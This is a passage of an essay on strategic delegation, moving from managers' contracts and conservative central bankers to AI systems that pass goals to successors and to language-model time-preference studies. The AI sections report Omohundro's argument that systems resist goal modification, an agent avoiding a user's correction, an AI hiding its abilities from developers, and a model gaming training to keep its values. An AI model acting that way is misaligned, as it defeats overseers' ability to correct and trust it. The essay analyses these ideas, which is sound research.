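Merzoni objects that a target contract pays the same for many different actions, so it removes the manager's reason to cheat without giving a reason to cooperate. If the rival produces 3 units, the manager reaches the target with any output from 3 to 6. A manager with even a slight preference for running a larger firm would choose 6, and the rival's profit would fall from 18 to 9.

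Merzoni proposes contracts that give managers a definite reason to choose each output. Each contract pays the manager enough to stay only if both firms limit output. If one owner switches to a more aggressive contract, the other firm's manager sees this and demands a new contract. Both firms then renegotiate, and in the example each earns a profit of 11.52, so neither owner gains by switching. The threat of renegotiation can support any equal profit from 11.52 to 18 in this example. It works only if everyone can see the final contracts before the managers choose their outputs.

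Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, explain why the models give such different results. In Fershtman and Judd's model, an owner can make the manager produce more or less, but cannot change how the manager responds to the rival. If the rival adds one unit, the manager always cuts output by half a unit. Each owner takes advantage of this, and both produce too much. If pay can also depend on the rival firm's profit, the owner can choose the manager's response too. The example gives these results when both managers respond in the same way and each owner chooses the best contract of that type:

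| Manager's response if the rival adds one unit | Output of each firm | Profit of each owner |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts output by half a unit | 4.8 | 11.52 |
| Does not change output | 4 | 16 |
| Adds half a unit | 3.43 | 17.6 |

An owner gains little from aggression when the rival manager responds to expansion by expanding. Polo and Tedeschi proved that, with enough freedom in writing contracts, any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each principal gets at least what it could secure regardless of what the other side does. The fall in profit from 16 to 11.52 therefore comes from the assumption that owners can reward managers only for their own firm's profit and sales, rather than from mutual delegation alone.

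However, a theory that allows so many outcomes cannot by itself predict which one will occur. We would also need to know which contracts the principals can write and enforce, and whether their rivals can see those contracts, since rivals cannot respond to a hidden one.

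## The case for a delegate who dislikes inflation more than society does

Rogoff proposed that the government appoint a conservative central banker, meaning a delegate who gives output less weight, relative to inflation, than society does. The workers and firms who agree on wages appoint no delegates of their own, so the government avoids the race that cost the two owners part of their profits. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) recalls that he first circulated the paper in 1982 and found it difficult to publish, because economists were then looking for answers in increasingly sophisticated game theory rather than in institutions.

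In the model without shocks, the choice of banker is easy. A banker with no interest in output would choose zero inflation, and output would stay at its sustainable level, as it does under any banker whose preferences people know. The choice is harder if unforeseen shocks can hit the economy after wages are set.

### Adding shocks to the model

Suppose that output is now

y = π − πe + ε,

where ε is a supply shock, an unexpected change in what the economy can produce. A sudden rise in oil prices makes ε negative. The shocks average zero, and their variance, σ², measures how large they tend to be. Firms and workers agree on wages first, then the shock occurs, and then the banker chooses inflation. The banker can therefore respond to events that came too late for the wage agreements.

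Society's loss is still π² + λ(y − k)², where k is the output goal and λ is the weight on output. The delegate minimises the same expression with its own weight, b, in place of λ. It takes expected inflation as given and chooses

π = b(πe + k − ε)/(1 + b).

People know b but not the coming shock, so they expect the average of this, which works out at πe = bk. Substituting that back gives

π = bk − bε/(1 + b) and y = ε/(1 + b).

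The term bk is the inflation bias, which was λk without a delegate. The other term in the inflation equation is the delegate's response to the shock. After a bad shock, the delegate lets inflation rise so that output falls less. A delegate with a smaller b produces less inflation on average but also does less to protect output from shocks.

The table shows the results when λ and k are both 1. The ideal rule is the policy society would choose if it could bind itself in advance. It has no inflation bias and responds to shocks as society would want.

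| Who decides | Average inflation | Inflation after a shock of −1.5 | Output after a shock of −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegate with society's weight (b = 1) | 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| A conservative delegate (b = 1/2) | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| A delegate who cares only about inflation (b = 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| The ideal rule | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

### Why the best delegate is only moderately conservative

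Averaged over all possible shocks, society's loss is

b²k² + σ²(b² + λ)/(1 + b)² + λk².

The first term is the loss from the inflation bias. The second is the loss from shocks, which make both inflation and output vary. The third is the loss from output being on average k below society's goal, which no choice of banker can change. In *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998) describe the first loss as a matter of credibility and the second as a matter of flexibility.

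Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the condition for the best delegate:

bk²(1 + b)³ = σ²(λ − b).

The left side starts at zero and rises with b, while the right side falls and reaches zero when b equals λ. The two sides are therefore equal at exactly one value of b, between 0 and λ. This means the best delegate cares about output, but less than society does.

In Rogoff's argument, a delegate with society's own weight already responds to shocks in the way that is best for society. A small move away from that weight does almost no harm to the response, just as the ground is nearly level around the top of a hill. But average inflation falls as soon as b does. If λ and k are 1 and the variance of the shocks is 3.375, reducing b from 1 to 0.9 lowers the loss from the inflation bias by 0.19 and raises the loss from shocks by less than 0.005.

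The same reasoning works in reverse for a delegate who cares only about inflation. Raising b from 0 to 0.1 reduces the loss from shocks by 0.56, while the resulting inflation bias adds a loss of only 0.01. With these numbers, the best b is 1/2, so the delegate gives inflation twice as much weight relative to output as society does.

| Who decides | Cost of inflation bias | Cost of shocks | Cost nobody can remove | Expected loss |
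|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delegate with society's weight (b = 1) | 1 | 1.69 | 1 | 3.69 |
| The best conservative delegate (b = 1/2) | 0.25 | 1.88 | 1 | 3.13 |
| A delegate who cares only about inflation (b = 0) | 0 | 3.38 | 1 | 4.38 |
| The ideal rule | 0 | 1.69 | 1 | 2.69 |

The delegate who cares only about inflation leaves society worse off than no strategic delegation. This delegate keeps inflation at zero whatever happens, which gives the same result as a fixed rule of zero inflation. In this example, any delegate with a b below about 0.13 also leaves society worse off than no strategic delegation.

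*Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff's paper for a 1986 conference, gives the example of a country that has to prepare for a war and needs inflation to reduce the real value of its debts. A central bank that cared only about inflation would refuse to create it, which could be very harmful. Rogoff also expected legislators to complain that a conservative banker was keeping interest rates too high, and then to reappoint the banker because doing so keeps expected inflation low.

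Miller and Yuan (2005), in *Consistent Targets and Optimal Monetary Policy*, conclude instead that the best banker cares only about inflation. In their model, society always wants lower unemployment, and each further fall is worth as much as the last. A good year would then fully make up for a bad one, so steadying the economy would bring no benefit and an extreme banker would have no disadvantage. Rogoff's case for moderation therefore depends on assuming that one large fall in output does more harm than several small ones with the same total. This is plausible if, for example, a deep recession leaves some people without work for a long time.

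### How conservative the banker should be

Rogoff proved that the extra weight on inflation should be positive and finite, but his proof does not give its size. Eijffinger, Hoeberichts and Schaling (1995), in *Optimal conservativeness in the Rogoff (1985) model*, first used a graph to find narrower limits and then derived an exact formula. Their graphical method also works in the simplified model. If a delegate multiplies society's weight on inflation by 1 + x, then b equals λ/(1 + x), and the condition for the best delegate becomes

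x = (k²/σ²)(1 + λ/(1 + x))³.

As x rises, the right side falls and the left side rises, so the two are equal at exactly one value of x. The right side starts at (k²/σ²)(1 + λ)³ and falls towards k²/σ², so the best x lies between those two values. In the example, the limits are about 0.3 and 2.4, and the best x is 1. Finding the exact value in general requires solving a fourth-degree equation, which Eijffinger and colleagues did using Lodovico Ferrari's sixteenth-century method.

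The graph also shows how the best banker depends on the country. Anything that raises the curve calls for a more conservative banker. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts reach these conclusions in a model based on unemployment:

- A higher natural rate of unemployment calls for a more conservative banker because it increases the temptation to create surprise inflation. In the simplified model, k plays this role. Doubling it from 1 to 2 lowers the best b from 0.5 to about 0.28.
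- Larger shocks call for a less conservative banker because society then gains more from a flexible response.
- A society that cares more about unemployment should choose a banker whose preferences are further from its own. If λ rises from 1 to 2, the best b rises to about 0.76, but that is only 38 per cent of society's weight, compared with 50 per cent before.

A society that worries more about unemployment should choose a more conservative banker, because the more it cares about output, the larger the inflation bias it would suffer under a banker who shared its preferences. Hoeberichts (1998), in *The Design of Monetary Institutions*, adds that a country should choose a more conservative banker if it is less open to trade and its real exchange rate is steadier.

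The size of the shocks also determines how much a conservative banker can achieve. In each row of the next table, λ and k are 1, and the ideal rule would reduce the loss by 1 compared with a delegate who shares society's preferences.

| Variance of the shocks | Best b | Loss with society's weight | Loss with the best b | Loss with b = 0 | Loss under the ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.50 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
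| 3.375 | 0.50 | 3.69 | 3.13 | 4.38 | 2.69 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 10.00 | 9.73 | 17.00 | 9.00 |

The best conservative banker achieves about 77 per cent of what the ideal rule would when shocks are small, 56 per cent when they are medium and 27 per cent when they are large. The extreme banker is better than none if the variance of the shocks is below 2. A country with a stable economy and a serious inflation problem therefore loses little by choosing a banker who is too strict, but the same mistake can do great harm in an unstable economy.

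A central bank may also have to share its decisions with the government. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts model this by assuming policy minimises a weighted average of the two parties' losses. The banker's effect on policy then depends on the banker's extra weight on inflation multiplied by the banker's share of influence. In the example, a banker with full control should give inflation twice society's weight. A banker with half the influence would need to give it three times society's weight to produce the same policy, and one with a quarter would need to give it five times. A government can therefore partly make up for a weak central bank by appointing a stricter banker.

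### Walsh's contract

In the main example, even the best conservative banker leaves society with a loss of 3.13, compared with 2.69 under the ideal rule. No choice of banker can close this gap, because one number, b, determines both average inflation and the response to shocks. Later economists looked for ways to reduce average inflation without changing the response.

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed tying the banker's rewards to the inflation rate. In the example, the banker would have society's preferences but would also pay a penalty of 2 for each unit of inflation. The banker would minimise

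π² + (y − 1)² + 2π

and would therefore choose π = (πe − ε)/2. If people expected inflation of 1, the banker would on average choose 1/2, and if they expected 1/2, the banker would choose 1/4. Only an expectation of zero is correct on average. Inflation is then −ε/2 and output is ε/2, exactly as under the ideal rule, and the expected loss is 2.69. For other values of λ and k, the right penalty is 2λk per unit of inflation.

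The penalty works because the extra temptation that creates the bias is the same every year. In the example, the banker gains 2 from each additional unit of inflation, whatever the shock, so a constant penalty of 2 per unit cancels the temptation. A conservative banker's extra dislike of further inflation is strongest when inflation is already high, and so it holds the banker back after a bad shock, when society wants more inflation to be allowed.

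Under this contract the banker also earns a reward whenever inflation is below zero. A shock of −1.5 leads to inflation of 0.75 and a penalty of 1.5, while a shock of 1.5 leads to inflation of −0.75 and a reward of 1.5. The payments average zero because inflation averages zero. The government can add a fixed salary to make the job attractive. The government does not need to see the shocks, since the payment depends only on inflation. Walsh found that the contract works even when the central bank has private information.

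Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, suggest that instead of money, the penalty could be a lower chance of reappointment, or the harm to a banker's reputation when outside experts publish a critical review. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, describes New Zealand's system as the closest to such a contract, with clear procedures for setting short-run targets and holding the bank to account. Such a contract still depends on the government's willingness to enforce it, even in years when the government would have welcomed more inflation.

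### Svensson's lower target

Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, found that a change of target can achieve the same result. The banker gives inflation and output the same weights as society does, but aims for a lower inflation rate. The target should equal the rate that is best for society minus the inflation bias. In the example that is 0 − 1 = −1, so the banker minimises

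(π + 1)² + (y − 1)².

Since (π + 1)² equals π² + 2π + 1, this is the same as the loss under Walsh's contract plus a constant. The constant does not affect anyone's choices, so the banker again chooses π = (πe − ε)/2, and the expected loss is again 2.69. If the best inflation rate for society were 2 instead of 0, the target would be 1 and inflation would average 2.

Giving a banker a different inflation target also means giving them different preferences. Svensson's banker would like prices to fall by 1 each year, while society wants them to stay level. Svensson calls this banker "inflation-target-conservative" and Rogoff's "weight-conservative". Under Walsh's contract, the banker could be someone with ordinary views, but their pay gives them different aims at work. A banker with an output goal of zero, like the one content with the sustainable level of output in the model without shocks,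 would also choose π = (πe − ε)/2. All of these economists want a delegate whose aims differ from society's, but they disagree about which aim to change. Svensson's answer does better than Rogoff's in the simple model because it leaves the response to shocks unchanged.

A practical weakness of the lower target is that the bank will visibly keep missing it, since the banker aims for −1 and gets 0 on average. Svensson accepts that inflation may on average exceed such targets and that people may not fully believe them, but he thinks they are much easier to introduce than contracts. In Miller and Yuan's model, a lower target removes the bias whatever weight the banker gives to inflation, as long as the target is low enough for that weight. They still prefer the banker who cares only about inflation, because only that banker's target matches actual inflation.

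### When a conservative banker is still useful

Contracts and targets do so well in these examples partly because the inflation bias is the same every year. *Rogoff's "Conservative" Central Banker Restored* (Herrendorf and Lockwood, 1997) examines the case where wage setters learn something about a supply shock before they sign their wage contracts, which makes the inflation bias vary from year to year.

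Suppose in the example that everyone knows in advance whether a year will be poor, with output 1 lower than usual, or good, with output 1 higher. Half the years are of each kind, and the unexpected shocks still occur. In a poor year, output starts 2 below society's goal, so a banker with society's preferences produces an inflation bias of 2. In a good year, output starts at the goal and there is no bias. People foresee both cases, so the inflation does not raise output.

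A fixed target of −1 lowers inflation by 1 in every year. Before any unexpected shock, this leaves inflation of 1 in poor years and −1 in good years. The average is right, but the variation adds 1 to society's loss and has no benefit. A target of −2 in poor years and 0 in good years would remove the variation. If the target can't change, a conservative banker helps by reducing it.

| Delegate | Cost of foreseen variation in inflation | Cost of unexpected shocks | Cost nobody can remove | Expected loss |
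|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society's weight, target always −1 | 1 | 1.69 | 2 | 4.69 |
| b = 1/2, target always −1/2 | 0.25 | 1.88 | 2 | 4.13 |
| Society's weight, target −2 in poor years and 0 in good years | 0 | 1.69 | 2 | 3.69 |

The best b in the middle row comes from Rogoff's condition, with k² replaced by the variance of the foreseen shocks. So even when a target controls average inflation, the original trade-off still applies to the part of the bias that varies. Herrendorf and Lockwood found that the government may want a conservative banker even if it can also use an inflation contract, an inflation target, an employment target or any combination of them, as long as these instruments cannot adjust fully to circumstances.

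This condition probably holds in most cases. A contract that adjusted fully would have to state how much the economy can sustainably produce each year. Persson and Tabellini, who extended Walsh's contract in the 1990s, point out that economists can estimate this only with a model, and that different models give different answers, so the two sides might never agree on what the contract required. Their 2024 paper finds that if a contract cannot depend on sustainable output, and that output varies enough relative to unexpected shocks, the best contract also includes a penalty on the square of the deviation from target. This has much the same effect as appointing a conservative banker. The squared penalty should be heavier if sustainable output varies more, and lighter if unexpected shocks are larger.

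Svensson also found that his own remedy, an inflation target, is not enough if high unemployment tends to last into the following year. The inflation bias then depends on the current state of the economy, so a fixed target removes it only on average. A target that changes with the state of the economy removes all of the bias, but inflation still varies too much. To match the ideal rule, the government has to combine a changing target with a weight-conservative banker.

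The contract and the target also stop being equivalent if the government does not know how strongly the banker dislikes inflation. Suppose the government sets a target of −1, but the banker gives inflation twice as much weight as society does. Once people know this, inflation averages −0.5 instead of zero. If the banker gives inflation half as much weight as society, it averages 1. Under Walsh's contract, inflation averages zero in both cases, because the penalty of 2 still cancels the temptation exactly. Hoeberichts likewise found that the best simple contract does not depend on how uncertain the government is about the banker's preferences, while the best target does. He also found that adding a squared penalty improves the result, and noted that this supports Herrendorf and Lockwood's defence of Rogoff.

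In 2021, Rogoff described the conservative banker as "one illustrative example" in a paper about many possible targets, including inflation, the money supply and total spending. He thought the main lesson was that any realistic model has a trade-off between credibility and flexibility, so a central bank should give only limited weight to any target. He accepts that Svensson and others made major contributions by arguing that a well-chosen rule could avoid the trade-off. But a sensible rule has to allow for changes in the economy, and a government can misuse that freedom to create inflation. Rogoff also thinks the financial crisis of 2008 counts against their argument, because he believes central banks made the recession deeper and longer by being slow to set their usual rules aside.

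### When inflation is too low

In all of these models, the policymaker is tempted to create too much inflation. After the financial crisis, many central banks had the opposite problem. They had cut interest rates to about zero and could not cut them much further. A central bank in that position wants people to expect more inflation, which would make borrowing cheaper in real terms, but can't make them expect it.

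Nakata and Schmidt (2014), in *Conservatism and Liquidity Traps*, found that the prospect of interest rates falling to zero lowers inflation even while rates are above zero. A conservative banker also reduces this problem, because Rogoff's banker wants inflation to be close to its target and dislikes a shortfall as much as an excess. In Nakata and Schmidt's model, appointing such a banker makes society better off whether or not interest rates are at zero.

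A contract or a lower target designed to prevent high inflation would make this problem worse. Persson and Tabellini study an economy with both problems and find that the best contract may have to reward inflation instead of penalising it. In a rough calculation, they assume that the best inflation rate for society is 2 per cent and that interest rates are stuck at zero a quarter of the time. The target for the rest of the time should then be about 2.5 per cent, which is above the best rate, whereas Svensson advised setting it below. They also calculate that the penalty and the reward would cancel out if the old inflation bias were about 0.6 percentage points. A government that uses a contract or a changed target therefore has to know which problem is larger. Extra weight on inflation is less precise, but it pulls inflation towards the target from either side.

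A conservative banker may be useful even if there is no bias in either direction. In *Reassessing Central Bank Reputation*, Caravello, Carrasco and Martínez-Bruera (2025) assume that people trust the long-run inflation target but are unsure how firmly the bank will respond when costs rise. If people think the bank is strict, a rise in costs raises the inflation they expect by less, so the bank can control inflation with a smaller loss of output. The bank therefore does best to respond more strongly than its own preferences would suggest, to build its reputation. But to do this well, it has to track what people believe about it and have an accurate model of the economy.

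Caravello and colleagues compare this policy with a stricter banker who does what seems best at each moment. The two policies give similar results, except after large shocks, which are rare. The stricter banker does better than a bank that attempts the best policy but underestimates how sure people are of their beliefs about it, or how strongly inflation responds to output. These results come from simulations of one model, but they suggest that a delegate with suitable preferences can partly replace a complicated calculation.

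### Other preferences that matter

A government can look for patience in a central banker as well as a dislike of inflation. In his conference paper, Rogoff suggests an unusually patient banker, because in Barro and Gordon's model of reputation, patience makes promises of low inflation easier to believe. Long terms of office might have a similar effect on bankers of ordinary patience, because they would still be in office when people responded to a broken promise.

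Rogoff also models society as a single principal that wants the best for everyone, but in practice politicians appoint the central banker. In the model of Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), some shocks to unemployment reflect the government's competence. The government and the central bank know how competent the government is, but voters see only unemployment, which also depends on monetary policy. The choice of banker therefore affects what voters can learn about the government before an election, which gives politicians a reason unrelated to inflation to prefer one banker to another.

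## The case for a successor that keeps its maker's goals

A government gains from appointing a conservative central banker because the banker's preferences differ somewhat from its own. By contrast, an AI system that builds its own successor, or rewrites itself, seems to have good reason to pass on its goals unchanged, because a successor with different goals would pursue those instead.

### Why a system would protect its goals

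The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). He argued that AI systems able to improve themselves will come to represent their goals as a utility function, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is. He also argued that almost all of them will then protect that function from modification.

He explained why in a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). When a system changes its own software, the change affects everything it does afterwards. A more efficient algorithm helps it for ever, but a change to its goals makes it work for ever towards something it does not now want. For example, a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion might give a system that loves books the goal of burning them. The system judges that prospect by its present goal, so it tries to prevent the change.

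Omohundro was writing about future versions of the same system, but the argument also applies to a separate successor, because the maker still judges the result by its present goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added that systems may protect themselves by creating and spreading out copies, or proxy agents that promote the same utility function. He expected the original to still want to survive, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of the copies' commitment.

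He also expected systems to remove inconsistencies from their preferences, because others could exploit them. Suppose the agent choosing between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday already has a right to the 16. On Monday a trader offers to swap this for a right to the 30, for a fee of 1. The agent agrees, since that day it values the 30 at 10 and the 16 at 8. On Tuesday the trader offers to swap back for a fee of 0.5. The agent agrees again, since it now values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15. It has paid 1.5 in fees to end up with the 16 it started with. An agent that foresaw the second swap would have refused the first.

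Foresight also determines whether a system protects its goals. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that try to maximise their reward from a program that scores the results of their actions. In one example, an agent on a grid is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area. The program mistakenly rewards it for rocks, but the user corrects the program if the agent passes by. An agent that judges the future by its current program, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks. Another agent uses the same program but plans as if it would control all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

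Omohundro's conclusion applies to what economists call a sophisticated agent. Such an agent protects its goals, including any mistakes in them, which can be bad for the people who build it.

### Dealings with other agents

Omohundro allowed some exceptions. One is that a system in conflict with others may gain by adding a preference for retribution to its utility function and showing them that it has done so. In the talk, he credited this exception to Carl Shulman, a researcher who had commented on the paper.

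Suppose an attacker could gain 5 by taking something worth 8 to an AI system. If the system retaliated, it would lose another 2 and the attacker would lose 10. A system that doesn't value retribution has no reason to retaliate once the attack has happened, so the attacker goes ahead and the system loses 8. If the system changes itself to value retribution at 3, it will retaliate. An attacker who knows this expects a net loss of 5 and stays away. By its original goals, the system is better off by 8.

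The system commits itself by changing its own preferences, much as Schelling's Row did by handing its move to a third party. Miller and Yampolskiy describe a similar case, in which a system vulnerable to blackmail makes itself dislike giving in and lets the blackmailer see the change.

Omohundro's 2013 article adds cases where another party demands that a system change its goals. A system that has become very poor might accept payment for adopting the goal of promoting a marketer's products. One that has lost a war might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones if it would otherwise be destroyed.

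The economic models suggest that situations where a system wants to change its goals could be common, although Omohundro described them as "rare and artificial". A firm with only a few rivals can gain from a manager who wants something other than profit, and AI systems that negotiate or trade with one another may be in a similar position. To show that an agent will preserve its reward function, Everitt and colleagues have to assume, among other things, that the function is private, meaning that it cannot itself affect the outside world. If others can see the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

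### Freezing today's weights

To an agent whose preferences shift, its own later selves are in some sense other agents. Miller and Yampolskiy use this idea to explain why such an agent might modify itself. Before the change, it multiplies a reward t days away by 1/(1+t), whatever the date. They propose that it should instead use

1/(1+t+m),

where m is the number of days since the change. The successor then gives every date the weight that its maker gave it on the day of the change.

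If the agent makes the change on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday. The successor multiplies Tuesday's 16 by 1/2 and Wednesday's 30 by 1/3. It compares 8 with 10, the same values the agent assigned on Monday, and waits.

The date of the change matters. If the agent waits until Tuesday, m is 0 and it chooses 16 over 15. Freezing its weights then would only make that day's preference permanent.

A frozen successor also becomes more patient as it gets older. On Monday, the agent gives nearly equal weight to two neighbouring days in the distant future, and its successor still does when those days arrive.

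| Days since the change | Weight on tomorrow relative to today | Reward tomorrow that is worth as much as 16 today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 32 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 24 |
| 10 | 11/12 | About 17.5 |
| 100 | 101/102 | About 16.2 |

Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent that keeps its original weights for each date is always consistent, so the method works for any set of weights. But freezing these weights can produce a strange successor. Their agent that counts only two steps at a time, for example, waits forever. If it froze its weights at the first step, it would collect the reward at the second, as planned, but would then be indifferent to everything from the third step on.

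### Reasons not to make the change

Miller and Yampolskiy think an agent cannot approve of its later self's different choices, because its utility function already includes the weights it wants all its choices to follow. But they give six reasons why an AI might leave its preferences unchanged, at least for a while.

The simplest reason an AI might give its successor the same goals it has is that it may be unable to change them. Its developers may have blocked such changes because they believed its goals were already right.

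An AI may also be unwilling, either because it dislikes modifying itself or because its goals conflict in ways it does not want to resolve. Miller and Yampolskiy compare such an AI to someone who wants to marry a very charitable person but is bothered that such people put strangers before their families. The suitor could remove the conflict by no longer minding the neglect, but might feel that this would change too much of who they are.

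The AI might also control its later self by other means, such as leaving it with less intelligence, fewer resources or poorer information. The later self would know what its predecessor wanted, and that the predecessor had been better placed to decide, so it might follow the old plan. This works badly if the predecessor cannot foresee the situations its weakened successor will face.

The AI might also delay changing its preferences if it is still under human control, because the change could reveal that it can depart from its developers' purposes. This makes the theory harder to test, since an AI that leaves its preferences unchanged may be incapable of changing them, unwilling to, or hiding its ability.

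The last two reasons apply only to AI systems far beyond today's. A system racing to claim resources in an expanding universe would lose some of them for good if it stopped for even a few nanoseconds to modify itself. And the new weights depend on how much time has passed, which, under relativity, differs between observers. Suppose a system sends a copy on a very fast journey, and 10 days pass for the original but only one for the copy. If both were then offered 16 now or 20 a day later, the original would wait and the copy would take the 16.

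### Planning around later selves

An agent that cannot bind itself can still plan for what it will do later. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, with its own weights on future rewards. They solve the game backwards from the last step, as Strotz's consistent planner does.

In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 immediately, or continue, receive 1 and then choose between two sequences of rewards. At the first step, it weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it weights rewards at the remaining two steps by 3 and 1.

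| Rewards at steps one, two and three | Value at the first step | Value of what remains at the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | No choice left |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

At the first step, the agent likes the bottom row most. But it knows that at the second step it would switch to the middle row, which it now values at only 5, so it takes the 4 immediately, which it values at 8. A naive agent would continue to the middle row and end up with 5. The agent that plans ahead would gain only 1 more from being able to bind itself.

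Lattimore and Hutter proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is at least one plan that no later self would want to depart from. But the agent has to know exactly how its weights will change, and there may be several such plans. Their agent that counts only two steps has two. One is to be ready to collect at every odd-numbered step, which earns it 1/2 at the first step. The other is to be ready at every even-numbered step, which earns it 2/3 at the second, where it collects because it expects to pass up the third step and does not care about the fourth. The theory does not guarantee that all the selves will settle on the same plan, and Lattimore and Hutter consider this another reason to build agents with consistent weights.

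They also proved that small departures from consistent weights, such as rounding errors, can cause only small losses. A successor therefore does not need a perfect copy of its maker's weights.

### When a copy is enough

A frozen successor solves the agent's problem in the 16-or-30 case because nobody else is involved. The result changes if the maker needs to influence what other people expect.

Suppose an AI system multiplies the value of anything t days away by 1/(1+t). On Monday it orders a part that will be worth 20 to it on the day it arrives. The supplier would spend 8 to deliver the part on Tuesday and would expect a payment of 12 on Wednesday. No court would enforce the debt, and the two will never trade again. On Monday the system values the part at 10 and the payment at 4, so the deal is worth 6 to it. But on Wednesday it will already have the part and gain nothing by paying. The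 supplier foresees this and does not deliver.

A successor with Monday's weights does not help. It counts the payment as a loss of 4 instead of 12, but like Monday's system, it would still prefer to receive the part without paying. The supplier will deliver only if something makes refusing to pay worse for the successor than paying.

| Who decides on Wednesday | Loss from paying | Loss from refusing | Decision |
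|---|---|---|---|
| A system whose weights shift | 12 | 0 | Refuses |
| A successor with Monday's weights | 4 | 0 | Refuses |
| The same successor, but one that minds an unpaid debt as much as losing 15 that day | 4 | 5 | Pays |
| A system whose weights shift, facing a fine of 18 on Thursday | 12 | 9 | Refuses |
| A successor with Monday's weights, facing the same fine | 4 | 4.5 | Pays |

Like Rogoff's central banker, the successor in the third row wants something that its maker does not. An automatic payment that nobody can cancel would also work, whatever the successor's preferences. The last two rows combine both sources of time inconsistency. The fine gives the system a reason to pay, but because it comes a day later, it deters only a successor whose weights have not shifted.

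A faithful copy is therefore enough if the problem comes only from the maker's own changing preferences, but not if it comes from what other people expect. This is an inference from several models, and none of the papers proves it in this general form. It also leaves out reputation. If the system expected to order from the same supplier every week, a faithful copy might pay to keep receiving parts.

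### How language models weigh time

An AI gains little by freezing its preferences in a successor if they do not shift anyway. If they vary with the wording of a question, it has no obvious set of weights to pass on. Researchers have tested whether language models' preferences shift and whether they depend on wording by offering the models choices between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones.

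An early study, *LLM economicus?* (2024), found that all the models it tested discounted the future more steeply than people, for sums of up to $1,000 and delays of one month to 50 years. Later studies have mostly found models to be relatively patient. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found the models near the patient end of the range. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports discount rates three to eight times lower than people's. The studies used different models and questions, so they do not prove that newer models are more patient.

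A patient model can still be inconsistent. The usual formula for human discounting divides a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With a k of 1, this is the rule from the 16-or-30 case. *Temporal Preference Concepts* gives a k of about 0.013 for people and less than 0.005 for language models. An agent with a k of 0.005 would wait for the 30, but its preferences would still reverse over longer periods. If it could have 100 now or 150 in 180 days, it would value the 150 at about 79 and take the 100. If both rewards were a year further away, it would value them at about 35 and 40 and plan to wait for the 150.

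Researchers disagree about whether this formula describes language models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum 1 to 60 months later. The formula fitted GPT-4o's choices closely. It also fitted larger models better than smaller ones, while constant-rate discounting fitted them worse. This suggests that larger models may be more prone to reversals, but the main analysis left out models whose answers formed no consistent curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no orderly discounting in most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering.

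Some models' answers imply preferences that are rare in people. *Artificial Finance* estimates Gemini's median beta at 1.13, which means the model gives extra weight to delayed rewards. If we ignore ordinary discounting, such an agent would plan on Monday to take 32 on Tuesday instead of 30 on Wednesday, but on Tuesday it would value the 30 at 33.9 and wait. Four other models in the study seemed to value a sum more the later it came, which the paper says makes no economic sense.

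The models' choices also depend on how researchers prompt them. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. In *Temporal Preference Concepts*, reasoning step by step made one small model more biased towards the present and a larger one more patient.

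That study also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B, the small model the study focused on, chose the larger sum about half the time despite the deadline, mostly because of the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including those in the Claude family, chose correctly in at least 95 per cent of cases. Findings from small models may therefore be weak evidence about the strongest ones.

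Developers may be able to choose these preferences themselves. The same researchers shifted Qwen3-4B towards long-term or short-term answers by altering its internal activity as it ran. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied attitudes to risk instead of time and found that all twelve of their models were risk-averse. Further training gave one model whatever level of risk aversion they chose. If the same is possible for time, a developer could give a successor fixed weights whether or not the earlier model would have chosen them.

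### Whether a model wants to shape its successors

None of these experiments let a model choose its successor's preferences, so they do not show whether it would pass on its own. A model's reasoning during training might be more revealing, because training changes how later versions behave, but that reasoning could be hard to interpret. Suppose a model believes one answer is right but expects training to reward another. It might give the rewarded answer so that training does not weaken its honesty, but a model that only wanted a high score would give the same answer.

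A model that openly reasoned about protecting its goals could still be trying to do what its developers want, if it took those goals to be theirs, although the same reasoning could also preserve bad goals. To tell whether a model is protecting its own goals or serving its developers, researchers would need cases where the two sets of goals conflict.

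## Can the principal take the decision back?

In Schelling's game, Row gained from handing its move to a third party only because it could not ask for the move back. A government can usually take back a decision it has delegated to a central bank. It passes the law that sets up the bank and appoints the people who run it, so it can also replace them or change their instructions. Bennett McCallum based an objection to delegation on this point in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995).

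### The temptation moves to the government

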